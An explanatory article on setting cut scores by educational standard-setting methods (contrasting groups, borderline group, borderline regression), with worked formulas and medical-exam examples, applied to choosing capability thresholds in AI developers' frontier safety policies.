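# Setting AI capability cut scores from reference groups when almost no examinees exist

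## Pass marks set from groups of examinees, and why AI models are hard to fit

A cut score is the lowest test score that puts an examinee in the higher of two categories. A driving test has one cut score, between fail and pass, while a school test may have three or four categories, such as basic, proficient and advanced, with a cut score between each category and the next. Choosing cut scores is called standard setting, and its methods come from educational measurement, the field that studies how to build and interpret tests. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar choice when they test their models for dangerous abilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. Somebody has to decide which score is high enough to call for stronger safeguards.

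Kane (2002), writing for the people who run American bar examinations, distinguishes two meanings of "standard". The performance standard describes the least that an examinee must be able to do. For a new lawyer, this might be dealing competently with common legal problems, though not with specialised ones. The passing score is the point on the test's scale that should match that description. Choosing this score takes judgement, however much statistics goes into it. According to *Setting Performance Standards* (Cizek, Bunch and Koons, 2004), measurement theorists widely accept that a panel of judges creates the categories by turning a policy decision into a point on the score scale, rather than finding a boundary that already exists.

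Glass argued in 1978 that every method of setting a standard was arbitrary or rested on arbitrary premises, and that testers should avoid the practice. The usual reply was that a decision can rest on judgement without being thoughtless. Shepard, in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, accepts this but still objects that people just above and just below a cut score are practically indistinguishable, however carefully a panel has placed it. Shepard would therefore avoid cut scores when judging a school programme, which doesn't require passing or failing each pupil, but tolerate them for licences, which require a yes or no for each person. Deciding whether a particular AI model needs stronger safeguards looks more like deciding whether to grant a licence.

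### Reference groups and the two errors

Suppose a licensing authority needs a cut score for a new driving test marked out of 100. Before anyone takes the test, driving instructors name 100 of their learners who are fit to drive alone and 100 who are not. Each set is a reference group, a set of examinees whose classification somebody knows or judges without using the test score. All 200 then take the test. If the cut is 70, perhaps 15 of the unfit learners pass. These are false positives, members of the lower group who score at or above the cut. Perhaps 10 of the fit learners fail. These are false negatives, members of the higher group who score below the cut. Raising the cut to 80 might result in 5 false positives and 30 false negatives.

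Zieky and Perie explain in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* that moving the cut to reduce one error raises the chance of the other, so whoever sets it has to decide which error does more harm. They think the answer is easy for airline pilots, since licensing a bad pilot is clearly worse than turning away a good one. In most schools, they think reasonable people will disagree because the answer depends on values.

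Instructors will be unsure about some learners. A borderline examinee is one whose skill is at the point where the best of those who deserve to fail and the worst of those who deserve to pass look the same. Cizek (1996) observes in *Setting Passing Scores* that all standard setting refers to such a person, or to an abstraction like "borderline proficiency". The methods differ in whether the judges have to imagine that person or can find a real one.

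### Judging the items or judging the examinees

In an item-centred method (Kane and Cizek both use the term "test-centered"), judges read the test questions and estimate how a borderline examinee would do on them. In the most widely used one, which Angoff described in 1971, each judge estimates the probability that a borderline examinee would answer each question correctly. The sum of those probabilities is that judge's cut score, and the organiser averages the cut scores across judges. In Shepard's example, a judge who gives the borderline examinee an 80% chance on each of ten questions arrives at a cut score of 8. A panel can do all of this before anybody has taken the test.

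In an examinee-centred method, judges classify examinees and the organiser compares those classifications with the examinees' scores. The contrasting-groups method takes a lower and a higher reference group and puts the cut where it best separates their scores. The borderline-group method takes only examinees whom the judges consider borderline and sets the cut at their typical score, usually the median.

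Setting a cut score from groups of examinees grew out of known-groups validation, a way of checking whether a test works. For example, a psychologist with a new personality questionnaire can give it to populations that clinicians have already told apart and see whether the scores differ. In 1976 Berk turned this check into a way of choosing a cut score. Berk's method gives the test to one group of students who have been taught the material effectively and another group who have not, then picks the score that classifies the most students correctly. Nobody has to judge individual students, but Shepard points out that the cut depends on how little the untaught group happens to know, and on how long and how well teachers taught the other group. For basic skills that pupils acquire over twelve years of schooling, there is no untaught group.

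In *Basic skills assessment*, a manual for a set of school tests, Zieky and Livingston (1977) relied instead on people who knew the pupils. Teachers or other judges used evidence apart from the test to identify pupils who had clearly mastered the material and pupils who clearly had not, and these two sets formed the contrasting groups. Zieky and Livingston also introduced the borderline-group method that year. Their later book, *Passing Scores* (Livingston and Zieky, 1982), is a more general guide for anyone who has to choose a passing score on an educational or occupational test. In 1996, Cizek still called it the primary practical reference on the subject.

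Testers value these methods mainly because the judges already know how to do the judging. Teachers judge whether pupils are good enough for some purpose, and supervisors and professionals do the same for workers and colleagues. Hardly anyone has practice at estimating the chance that an imaginary borderline person will answer a given question correctly. Kane makes the same argument for licensing examinations, saying that any experience panel members have of applying professional standards comes from watching real practitioners at work.

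The record of the item-centred methods gives this some support. Shepard quotes Schoon, Gullion and Ferrara, who had watched expert committees set levels that would often have failed more than half the candidates, even though all of them had finished accredited courses and supervised field work. The item-centred methods also disagree with each other. In one comparison that Shepard cites, 23% of general surgery candidates failed under a method in which judges cross out the wrong answers that a borderline examinee would recognise, and 46% failed under a method in which judges first sort the questions by difficulty and relevance. In 1993 a National Academy of Education report called Angoff's procedure "fundamentally flawed" for setting achievement levels on the US national school assessment, on the grounds that judges may be unable to hold a borderline pupil in mind. That may have been too strong.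 Cizek noted three years later that few researchers had tested the claim, and expected the item-centred methods to stay in wide use.

According to Zieky and Perie, the contrasting-groups method is also the only one that lets the user estimate how often each of the two errors will happen. For dangerous abilities, this may be its bigger advantage.

All of this assumes that the judges have classified people correctly. A teacher asked to judge a pupil's writing may instead judge the pupil's punctuality. Zieky and Perie therefore require judges to know both the examinee's skill and the level needed to pass. Judges must assess the skill that the test measures, as it stood at the time of the test, and they should have no personal reason to be strict or lenient. They should also not see the test scores until they have finished, because a judge who knows the scores may just rank people by them.

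The method can also fail because of which examinees are available. Koffler applied the contrasting-groups method to an eleventh-grade mathematics test in New Jersey, and the two groups' scores overlapped so much that the resulting cut passed every pupil. This made the cut useless for a test meant to find pupils who lacked basic skills. Shepard suggests that the weakest pupils may have already dropped out of school, so teachers filled the lower group with pupils who would have counted as marginal anywhere else.

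### AI models as examinees

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards for an AI model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares AI companies' published policies, lists these thresholds first among the elements the policies share. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes them as the most common kind of threshold in use, but notes that capability is only an indirect proxy for risk.

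Developers often state these thresholds only in words, as performance standards in Kane's sense. Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. That wording doesn't specify how many questions a model would have to answer correctly on a virology test to reach the threshold. The same assessment found a quantitative definition for only one of Anthropic's thresholds, which concerned AI that accelerates AI development, and found no indication of how Anthropic would measure it.

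*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models. To earn full credit under it, a developer must state which scores would indicate that a worrying capability is present or absent, briefly justify those ranges, and say whether it set them before or after running the test. Its example of a justification is that the model exceeded a human expert baseline. A human baseline is the score of a group of people on a test that AI models also take.

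A numerical capability threshold works like a pass mark, except that the higher category is the dangerous one. The two errors are defined as before, but false negatives, rather than false positives, now endanger the public. A false positive is a harmless model that scores at or above the cut, so its developer pays for safeguards it did not need. A false negative is a dangerous model that scores below the cut and is released without those safeguards. An authority that wants to protect the public would therefore lower the cut for AI models, whereas it raises the cut for pilots. Advice written for licensing examinations is mostly about not passing the wrong person, so it needs to be reversed before it is applied to AI models.

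The examinee-centred methods need many examinees on both sides of the line, classified by someone who hasn't looked at their scores. Zieky and Perie suggest at least 100 in each category as a reasonable goal, and Kane thinks 50 to 100 performances in all would probably be enough. There are few AI models to begin with, and hardly any on the dangerous side. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, announces the first model that the company has placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. That classification is not independent of test results either, since OpenAI based it partly on further evaluations of the model. It is also hard to see who could play the driving instructor, who has sat beside the learner in traffic, because nobody wants to find out whether a model can help build a weapon by letting it help build one. An item-centred method would avoid the shortage of examinees,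 but its judges would have to imagine a barely dangerous model answering the questions, which is probably harder than imagining a barely competent pupil.

People are much easier to find, and uplift studies already recruit them. An uplift study is an experiment that compares people who have an AI model's help with people who have only ordinary resources such as the internet, to measure how much the model adds. Some developers define their thresholds in the same terms. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, for example, defines its thresholds for weapons by the uplift a model provides towards carrying out a threat scenario. The central figure in an uplift study is the aided novice, a person without training in the field who works with an AI model. Researchers score the person and the model as one unit. Anthropic's wording about people with a basic technical background describes much the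 same figure.

Unaided novices and trained experts could take the same test as the models, and their scores could stand in for the lower and higher reference groups that AI cannot supply. Each person's training would determine their group before anyone saw a score. This is closer to Berk's 1976 method, which used taught and untaught students, than to Zieky and Livingston's 1977 method, in which teachers sorted the pupils.

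## Setting a cut score from two contrasting groups

Once every examinee has a test score and an independent classification, the cut score takes only a short calculation, but getting classifications sound enough to use is harder.

### Carrying out the procedure

The organiser first writes down the standard in words. For a driving test, the standard might be that a learner can drive alone in ordinary town traffic without endangering anyone. If two instructors have different ideas of "fit to drive alone", they will sort the same learner into different groups, and their disagreement will later look like a weakness of the test.

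Judges need to know both the examinees and the required level. If they know only one, Zieky and Perie let the organiser supply the missing knowledge. Instructors who know their learners can read the written standard, and people who know the standard can watch the examinees at work. Judges of X-ray technologists, for example, could observe a procedure and inspect some of the pictures. A judge who hasn't seen enough of an examinee should decline to classify that person. Examinees can sometimes judge themselves. Students partway through a technical course can say whether their mathematics was good enough when they started, and the instructor can use their answers to set a cut score on the entrance test for the next intake.

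Judges must then classify each examinee without seeing the score. If the test is good, the classifications and scores will still largely agree, but only because both depend on the examinee's skill. Suppose an instructor has seen the marks and thinks 70 is about right for a pass. The instructor puts every learner at 70 or above in the "fit" group and everyone else in the "unfit" group. The two groups' scores don't overlap, so the calculation returns a cut of 70 with no errors of either kind, but that cut only repeats the instructor's opinion. Zieky and Perie describe a subtler version, in which a judge forms a standard from the first few examinees' scores and compares everyone else with those examinees, who may have been unusual.

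If there are too many examinees to classify, the organiser has to choose a sample. Zieky and Perie prefer to do this after the test, spreading the sample evenly over the scores where the cut might fall, so that the judges don't spend most of their time on people who scored far from the cut. On a test with 100 questions, this could mean ten examinees from each five-point interval. The examinees chosen at each level must represent everyone at that level.

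The Body of Work method, a later variant for essays and other written answers, narrows down the cut score in two rounds. Judges read everything a pupil wrote and place the whole booklet in a category without knowing its score. In Zieky and Perie's example, all the judges put every booklet below 46 points in "basic" and every booklet from 61 to 71 in "proficient", but they disagreed about those from 46 to 60. The cut score must lie in that range, so in the second round judges sort another 20 to 30 booklets from it.

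The organiser finally compares the two groups' scores and chooses the cut, using one of the rules described below.

### Groups formed by judgement and groups formed by background

Many studies form the groups without judges. Researchers who test surgical skills on simulators usually compare novices with experienced surgeons and assign them to groups by training record. Studies with and without judges are both called "contrasting groups" studies, but they rest on different assumptions.

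With judged groups, the organiser assumes that the judges can see the relevant skill and agree on how much is enough. With background groups, the organiser assumes that training is a good proxy for skill, so that practically no novice could do the job and practically every expert could. *Contrasting groups' standard setting for consequences analysis in validity studies* (Jørgensen, Konge and Subhi, 2018) explicitly requires that the novices be people who are not supposed to pass and the experts be people who all should.

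Defining the groups by background requires no judges, so there is no risk of scores leaking to them. It also makes it easier to find people who clearly belong in the lower group. Jørgensen and colleagues mention a study of surgical trainees that could not use contrasting groups for some of its tasks because too few trainees were judged incompetent. Complete beginners can fill that gap on a simulator, though hospitals can't let them operate on patients.

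On the other hand, a person's training record may not match their skill. A surgeon who has done an operation badly for years counts as an expert, and a gifted beginner counts as a novice. If the test places either of them correctly, the calculation treats that as an error. Sorting people by background also requires no judgment about how much skill is enough. An instructor who sorts learners has to think about what driving alone requires, whereas a researcher who recruits first-year residents and senior surgeons only has to check their records. The cut score depends on who happens to be in each group, as it does with Berk's taught and untaught students.

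### Where the two curves cross

Studies with background groups usually fit a normal (bell-shaped) curve to each group's scores. This requires only the group's mean and standard deviation (the spread of its scores). The organiser draws both curves with the same area and puts the cut where they cross between the two means.

A score at the crossing point is equally likely in either group. Setting the cut there also minimizes the sum of the two error rates. Just below the crossing point, raising the cut slightly lowers the false positive rate by more than it raises the false negative rate. Just above it, the opposite is true.

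Call the lower group's mean and standard deviation m₁ and s₁, and the higher group's m₂ and s₂. A normal curve's height at score x is proportional to (1/s) × exp(−(x − m)²/2s²). Setting the two heights equal and taking logarithms gives:

(x − m₁)²/s₁² − (x − m₂)²/s₂² = 2 ln(s₂/s₁)

If the spreads are equal, the right-hand side is zero and the solution is the midpoint between the means, (m₁ + m₂)/2. If they differ, the equation is a quadratic. Thiele and Hirschfeld (2023), in *Confidence intervals and sample size planning for optimal cutpoints*, give the solution that serves as the cut, which in this notation is:

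c = [m₂s₁² − m₁s₂² − s₁s₂√((m₂ − m₁)² + (s₁² − s₂²) ln(s₁²/s₂²))] / (s₁² − s₂²)

One of the surgical studies that Jørgensen and colleagues reanalysed had 26 novices (mean 333, standard deviation 96) and 11 experts (mean 497, standard deviation 52). The first two terms in the formula come to 497 × 9,216 − 333 × 2,704 = 3,679,920. The square root is about 186.8, and multiplying it by 96 × 52 gives roughly 932,300. Subtracting that from 3,679,920 and dividing by 6,512 gives 421.9, which agrees with the study's cut of 422.

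The cut score of 422 is seven points above the midpoint of 415 because the experts' scores are less spread out than the novices'. It is 0.93 standard deviations above the novices' mean, so 17.7% of novices would pass according to the fitted curve. It is 1.44 standard deviations below the experts' mean, so 7.5% of experts would fail. The actual rates were similar, with 5 of the 26 novices passing (19.2%) and 1 of the 11 experts failing (9.1%). Jørgensen and colleagues recommend reporting both the fitted and the actual rates, since one unusual person can change the count a lot in a small group. None of the studies they examined had done so.

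The quadratic has a second solution, at about 708. The novices' curve is so wide that it rises above the experts' curve again at very high scores, so a score of 720 would count as evidence of inexperience. This second solution is a by-product of fitting bell curves and has no practical meaning, but a program that solves the equation without checking might return it as the cut score.

The larger risk is that the scores aren't normally distributed. On one of the colonoscopy simulators in the same reanalysis, the fitted curves predicted practically no errors, yet 1 of 15 trainees passed and 1 of 10 experienced doctors failed. Adding examinees doesn't solve this problem. Thiele and Hirschfeld simulated skewed scores and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the cut as if the scores were normal. With 500 examinees, the intervals contained the true cut less than half the time. Scores tend to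 be skewed when a test is very hard or very easy for one of the groups, so the organiser should plot them before using the formula. Transforming the scores, for example by taking logarithms, can sometimes make them close enough to normal.

The organiser could avoid fitting curves by trying every possible cut and counting the errors. Thiele and Hirschfeld report that this gives less stable cuts than smoothing the data, or than fitting normal curves when the scores are normally distributed.

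### The score at which half the examinees are competent

Zieky and Perie start from the scores instead of the groups. At each score, or in each narrow band of scores, the organiser calculates the percentage of examinees the judges called competent. This percentage is low at the bottom of the scale and high at the top, and the obvious cut is the score where it reaches 50%.

In real data, the percentage of examinees who are competent doesn't rise steadily with the score, especially when there are only a few examinees at each score. If 40% are competent at 68, 60% at 69 and 45% at 70, the dip at 70 is probably chance. Zieky and Perie suggest drawing a smooth curve through the points by hand, or replacing each percentage with the average of itself and its two neighbours, preferably giving more weight to scores with more examinees. Because different smoothing methods can give slightly different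 cuts, they advise choosing one before collecting the data, so that nobody can accuse the organiser of picking the method that gave a convenient answer.

Logistic regression does the smoothing with an equation. It assumes that the logarithm of the odds of being competent rises in a straight line with the score:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + bx

Here p is the probability that an examinee with score x is competent, and software estimates a and b from the data. When p is 50%, the left-hand side is zero, so the cut is −a/b. If the driving test gave a = −14 and b = 0.2, the cut would be 70. A learner scoring 75 would have a 73% chance of being fit to drive.

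The straight line is exact when both groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread. If the spreads differ, the true line is curved and the equation needs an x² term. Koffler's analysis of the New Jersey mathematics test, which Shepard describes, used a quadratic rule. Logistic regression also doesn't give a single cut if every competent examinee scores above every incompetent one, because an infinitely steep curve placed anywhere in the gap between the groups fits the data perfectly.

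The 50% rule and the crossing point can give quite different cut scores, because the 50% rule depends on how many competent and incompetent examinees there are. In the surgical example, novices outnumber experts by 26 to 11. At the crossing point of 422, where the two equal-area curves have the same height, an examinee from this sample is more than twice as likely to be a novice as an expert. According to the fitted curves, the chance of being an expert reaches 50% only at 447.

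Which rule is safe to use depends on how the organiser found the examinees. Sampling evenly across the scores, as Zieky and Perie recommend, preserves the percentage of competent people at each score but distorts each group's overall distribution, so the means and standard deviations need correcting before they go into the crossing-point formula. Recruiting novices and experts separately preserves each group's distribution, but the percentage of experts at a given score then depends on how many of each the organiser recruited. With 110 experts and 26 novices from the same populations, the 50% point would have been much lower than 447.

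### Giving the two errors different weights

Suppose the surgical test measured a dangerous ability, so a regulator must not miss the experts. The regulator decides that a false negative does five times as much harm as a false positive.

Let q be the proportion of examinees who belong to the higher group. The expected harm per examinee is then:

(cost of a false negative) × q × (share of the higher group below the cut) + (cost of a false positive) × (1 − q) × (share of the lower group at or above the cut)

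To find the cut that minimises this, the organiser multiplies the height of the higher group's curve by k and looks for the new crossing point, where:

k = (cost of a false negative / cost of a false positive) × q/(1 − q)

This adds 2 ln k to the logarithm inside the square root of the crossing-point formula. If the two kinds of error are equally serious and the groups are the same size, k is 1 and the formula doesn't change. The table applies this adjustment to the novices and experts in the surgical example.

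| Harm of a false negative compared with a false positive | Novices to experts among examinees | Cut | Novices at or above | Experts below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 to 1 | 422 | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| Five times | 1 to 1 | 384 | 30% | 1.5% |
| Equal | 26 to 11 | 447 | 12% | 17% |
| Five times | 26 to 11 | 403 | 23% | 3.5% |
| Five times | 9 to 1 | 439 | 14% | 13% |

With equal numbers in each group, treating a missed expert as five times as bad as a flagged novice lowers the cut by 38 points. The share of experts the test misses falls from 7.5% to 1.5%, and the share of novices it flags rises from about 18% to 30%. But if only one examinee in ten is an expert, the same weighting puts the cut at 439, higher than if the regulator had ignored both the weighting and the group proportions. Novices are so numerous in that population that flagging even a small percentage of them produces many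 false positives.

The relevant proportion is the one among the people or models that will later take the test. The proportion in the study rarely matches it, since a researcher may have recruited 11 experts only because 11 were available. If nobody knows the real proportion, the organiser can calculate the cut score for several plausible values and show how much it changes. When the groups overlap heavily and one greatly outnumbers the other, the adjusted curves may not cross at all, in which case the rule puts every examinee in the same category.

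Using the unadjusted crossing point still assumes a cost ratio, meaning how much worse it is to miss an expert than to pass a novice. For normal scores, this point maximises Youden's index, which is the share of the higher group correctly classified plus the share of the lower group correctly classified, minus one. Medical researchers often choose cuts this way, and *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* points out that the implied cost ratio depends on how common the condition is. With 11 experts among 37 examinees, a cut of 422 is the best choice only if missing an expert is about 2.4 times as bad as passing a novice. With one expert in ten, the ratio would have to be nine, and with one in a hundred, 99. A regulator who keeps the same cut as dangerous models become more common therefore changes the implied cost ratio, probably without intending to.

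The direction of these adjustments is easy to get wrong. *Estimating the optimal threshold for a diagnostic biomarker* presents a formula equivalent to the one above for a marker whose high values indicate disease. It then recommends a low threshold for a rare disease to avoid false alarms, although the formula gives a high one.

The 50% rule can be adjusted using the same weights for the two errors. Zieky and Perie reason that if passing an unqualified person is twice as bad as failing a qualified one, the cut belongs where there are two qualified examinees for every unqualified one, or 67% qualified. If it is three times as bad, the cut belongs at 75%. For a dangerous ability, a false negative is the worse error, so the cut moves down. If a false negative is five times as bad as a false positive, the cut belongs where one examinee in six has the ability, or about 17%. In the driving example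 with a = −14 and b = 0.2, that would lower the cut from 70 to 62.

Few officials could say offhand how many times worse one error is than the other. Zieky and Perie suggest asking instead whether they would pass or fail an entire group of 100 people, 50 qualified and 50 not. An official who would fail the group is asked again with 70 qualified and 30 not, and the mix is adjusted until the official can't decide. For AI models, the question could be whether to require stronger safeguards for 100 models with the same score if 17 of them were dangerous. Someone who finds that a close call is treating a missed dangerous model as about five times as bad as unnecessary safeguards on a safe one.

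### What the judges respond to

All of these calculations take the classifications as correct. If the judges are strict, the cut goes up. Shepard shows how this happens when judges put every doubtful examinee in the lower group. That group then includes people with fairly good scores, so its curve extends further up the scale and the crossing point moves up. Telling the judges to leave out doubtful cases helps only a little, since they will differ over who is doubtful and may remove more from one group than the other. Leaving these cases out also makes the test look more accurate than it is, because the examinees who are hardest to classify are no longer in the data.

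When judges rate pupils on likeability or effort instead of skill, they put some pupils in the wrong group. This brings the two groups' scores closer together and makes the test look worse than it is. The organiser can reduce these errors by telling judges which qualities to ignore as well as which to judge.

*Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards* (Tappan, Freeland and colleagues, 2025) compares cut scores from two methods on a practical test for physical therapy students. Each student had to help a person acting as a patient to roll over, sit up and lie down in bed, while an assessor scored them on a 48-item checklist. Straight after each performance, the same assessor said whether the student should pass or fail. Of the 85 students, 73 passed and 12 failed. The score distributions of the two groups crossed at 83.3%, which was taken as the cut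 score. A separate panel of nine judges used Angoff's method and arrived at 67.8%.

The researchers applied both cuts to the scores of an earlier class of 92 students. Ninety-one would have passed under the Angoff cut, but only 66 under the contrasting-groups cut. Different judges took part in the two exercises, which may explain part of the gap. The researchers also didn't follow the students into their first clinical placement, so we can't tell which cut was more accurate.

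Tappan and colleagues then tested whether the assessors' verdicts depended on the total score or only on the 14 items that the Angoff panel had unanimously considered essential for the patient's safety. Each additional point on the safety items multiplied the odds of a pass by about 19, although this estimate is very rough because only 12 students failed (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 157). The total score had no statistically significant effect once the analysis accounted for the safety items. The assessors seem to have judged mainly whether the student was safe, while most of the test's marks were for other things. A cut on the total score represents that standard poorly, because a student can make up for a dangerous mistake by doing well on communication and paperwork. The researchers preferred a method with separate cuts for the safety items and the rest.

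The assessors also gave their verdicts just after filling in the checklist, and Tappan and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces bias. An assessor who has ticked "no" a dozen times has a good idea of the score without adding it up.

The methods don't always disagree this much. *Establishing a minimum passing score for the rating scale in simulation training*, a study of a procedure for giving the lung treatment surfactant, used Angoff's method, the borderline-group method and contrasting groups on the same test, and the cuts ranged only from 63.4% to 70.6%. Jørgensen and colleagues cite a surgical study in which contrasting groups and two methods based on borderline examinees gave similar cuts. That agreement is weaker support if the methods used the same assessors' ratings, because any mistakes in the ratings would affect all three cuts.

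### When the groups are too far apart

Groups defined by background avoid the problem of unreliable judges, but researchers tend to recruit people from opposite ends of the range of experience. Jacobsen, Ghidinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of surgical skills on a novel expert-informed immersive virtual reality simulator*, tested 12 first-year residents and 11 experienced surgeons on a simulated operation to repair a broken wrist. Residents could have done at most ten of these operations under supervision, and surgeons had to have done or supervised at least 75, so the study included nobody in between.

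The residents averaged −1.6 points and the surgeons 61.9, out of 100. The fitted curves crossed at 34.0, with every resident below that score and every surgeon above it. Any cut between the best resident and the worst surgeon would have classified these 23 people equally well, so the choice of 34.0 depended entirely on the shape of the curves where there were hardly any data. The 95% confidence interval for the cut ran from 23.9 to 44.1.

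The researchers had also used the groups to decide what went into the score. They dropped one of the 32 measures, the distance between the screws and the fracture lines, because the residents did better on it than the surgeons. They reasonably explained that the simulator gives no sense of touch, so a surgeon couldn't feel the fracture as in a real operation. But removing a measure because it ranks the groups the wrong way makes the groups look further apart, and they then used the same 23 people to show how well the score separates the two groups. Testing the revised score on new people would have been a fairer check.

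A pass mark has to sort people such as a resident who has done 40 operations, and a perfect separation between novices and experts gives little information about them. Jacobsen and colleagues accept that their cut is probably too low to mark real proficiency, because the surgeons had only one attempt on an unfamiliar simulator and would have scored higher with practice. *Setting proficiency standards for simulation-based mastery learning* raises a similar concern about a hip-surgery simulator, where comparing novices with experts gave a cut of 91%. Even that may be too low for deciding when a trainee is ready to operate on patients under supervision.

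Recruiting people who have performed 10 to 75 operations would fill the gap, but their training records wouldn't show which group they belonged in, so somebody would have to watch them operate and decide.

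## Setting a cut score from borderline examinees

The borderline-group method uses only the people who are hardest to place in a contrasting-groups study, such as the resident who has done 40 operations.

### Picking out the borderline group

Zieky and Perie divide the work into five steps. The organiser chooses the judges, then has them agree on what adequate, inadequate and borderline skill look like. The judges name the examinees they consider borderline. The organiser looks up those examinees' scores and sets the cut at the median. The judges need the same qualifications as in the contrasting-groups method, and they still shouldn't see the scores before naming examinees.

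Judges have much less work when they only need to identify borderline examinees, because they don't have to classify everyone or even a representative sample. A driving instructor with 60 learners might name only five. But few examinees are truly borderline, and judges may have trouble finding them.

Suppose seven borderline learners score 62, 66, 68, 70, 71, 73 and 95. The median is 70 and the mean is 72. The learner who scored 95 probably wasn't borderline. Zieky and Perie prefer the median because it keeps one mistake like this from moving the cut.

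They also use the spread of the scores to check whether the method is working. If most of the group scores between 66 and 73, the method is working. If the scores run from 40 to 95, the judges may have included people they hardly knew, judged something the test doesn't measure, or applied different standards. The median looks precise even when the scores vary this widely, so the organiser should report the spread with it.

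A cut at the median fails about half of the borderline examinees. An organiser who is more worried about false negatives could use a lower percentile, such as the 25th. But the method gives no error rates, so an organiser who considers a false negative, say, twice as bad as a false positive can't tell which percentile to use.

### The modified form in clinical examinations

Most of the research on borderline methods comes from medical schools, which test practical skills in an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Candidates move around a circuit of rooms called stations and do a short task in each, such as examining a painful knee. An examiner at each station scores the candidate on a checklist and also gives an overall rating, such as fail, borderline, pass or good.

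The Medical Council of Canada began using these ratings to set its pass mark in 1994 (Rothman, Dauphinee and colleagues, 1997, *Optimizing the Input of Physician Examiners in Setting Standards*). In this modified borderline-group method, the organiser averages the checklist scores of all the candidates rated borderline at a station. That average is the station's cut, and the station cuts add up to the cut for the whole examination. If borderline candidates average 12 out of 20 at one station and 15 out of 20 at another, the pass mark for the two together is 27 out of 40.

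The organiser doesn't need a separate panel because the examiners are already in the room, and they judge a performance they have just watched. But like Tappan and colleagues' assessors, they have also just filled in the checklist, so their ratings aren't independent of the checklist scores.

Zieky and Livingston's judges applied the word "borderline" to a person, but in the modified form an OSCE examiner applies it to a few minutes of work. *Problematizing the concept of the 'borderline' group in performance assessments* (Homer, Pell and Fuller, 2017) covers 283 final-year medical students at 13 stations. Between 9% and 26% of students were rated borderline at each station, and individual students received from zero to seven borderline ratings.

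The researchers then compared one station with each of the other twelve. On average, 27% of students were borderline at one of the two stations but not at the other. About 16% of students were borderline at the first station and about 17% at a typical other one, so 27% is roughly what we would expect if ratings at different stations were unrelated. The weakest students overall received more borderline ratings, so the pattern isn't entirely random. Still, the cut for the whole examination is a sum of scores from largely different people. Homer and colleagues recommend also requiring candidates to pass a minimum number of stations, so that they can't make up for several serious weaknesses with high marks elsewhere.

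### When "borderline" means "not sure"

A judge may hesitate over an examinee because the examinee's skill is middling, or because the judge hasn't seen enough to tell. Only the first kind of examinee belongs in the borderline group, but judges can easily put both kinds there. Some rating forms combine the two. *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training*, a review of South African practice, gives "borderline/not sure" as an example of the middle rating, between "clearly a family physician" and "clearly not a family physician".

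Examinees whom the judges don't know well could have any level of skill, so including them in the borderline group tends to pull its mean score towards the average for the whole class. Suppose ten learner drivers really are borderline and average 65. If the instructors add ten learners they have barely seen, and these average 80 like the rest of the class, the group's mean rises by 7.5 points to 72.5, and the cut score rises with it.

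Examiners who are sure how well someone performed may still disagree about what "borderline" means. According to *Borderline grades in high stakes clinical examinations*, some definitions describe a performance that is neither a clear pass nor a clear fail, while another describes a graduate who meets the standard by the smallest possible margin, and so passes. If examiners use the second definition and the organiser sets the cut at the borderline group's average score, about half of the people they consider just good enough will fail.

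A separate "cannot judge" option on the form would make it easier for judges to leave out anyone whose skills they don't know. The organiser can also tie the standard to a kind of person judges would recognise. In its guidance *Standard setting in an OSCE*, the UK's Royal College of Emergency Medicine asks examiners to picture a registrar (a senior trainee) on the first day in the job for one examination and a consultant on the first day for another. Abed and Elaraby (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Using a Borderline Students' Characteristics Model on Reliability*, gave raters a fuller description, based on interviews with experienced raters, of how a borderline student questions, examines and talks to patients, along with some general personal characteristics.

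Training doesn't remove the disagreement. In Homer and colleagues' examination, the organisers assigned students to four hospital sites at random and gave all the examiners the same training. At one station, the cuts calculated for each site were 13, 15, 17 and 18 marks. A student with 16 marks would have passed at two sites and failed at the other two. Examiners at least have years of experience with weak and strong students, but nobody has that experience with borderline AI models.

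### Borderline regression

The borderline-group method ignores most of the data, and it cannot produce a cut score if no examinee is borderline. Borderline regression solves both problems. The organiser turns the ratings into numbers, plots every examinee's score against their rating, fits a straight line, and uses the line's value at the borderline rating as the cut score.

The usual line is the least-squares line, which makes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the scores and the line as small as possible. If x is a candidate's rating, y is their score, and x̄ and ȳ are the means, the slope b and intercept a are:

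b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

a = ȳ − bx̄

The cut is then a + b × (borderline rating).

In an invented example, five candidates are each rated 1 (fail), 2 (borderline), 3 (pass) or 4 (good). Their mean rating is 3 and their mean score is 64.

| Rating | Score | Rating − 3 | Score − 64 | Product | (Rating − 3)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | −2 | −24 | 48 | 4 |
| 3 | 62 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
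| 3 | 66 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 74 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 78 | 1 | 14 | 14 | 1 |
| Total | | | | 72 | 6 |

The slope is 72/6 = 12, so each step up the rating scale adds 12 points. The intercept is 64 − 12 × 3 = 28. At the borderline rating of 2, the line gives a cut score of 28 + 12 × 2 = 52, even though none of the five candidates had that rating.

On some scales the borderline falls between two ratings. *Assessing the validity of an OSCE*, which covers a test of rare and urgent hormonal conditions, used six ratings and read the line at 3.5. The organiser can also read a second cut at a higher rating, as *Two-point regression standard setting* (2026) does for excellence.

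Regression can produce a much stricter standard than a conventional pass mark. Mahat, Ab Manan and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Borderline Regression Standard Setting Method to a Traditional Method*, applied it to 131 medical students at 20 stations, using a four-point scale like the one above. The average cut was 11.93 out of 20, against the university's fixed mark of 10, and the average failure rate at a station rose from 10.7% to 20.4%. They consider regression more accurate because its cut had a smaller margin of error. That comparison makes little sense, since a mark fixed at 50% in advance doesn't vary with the sample. The fixed mark's weakness is that it ignores how hard each station is.

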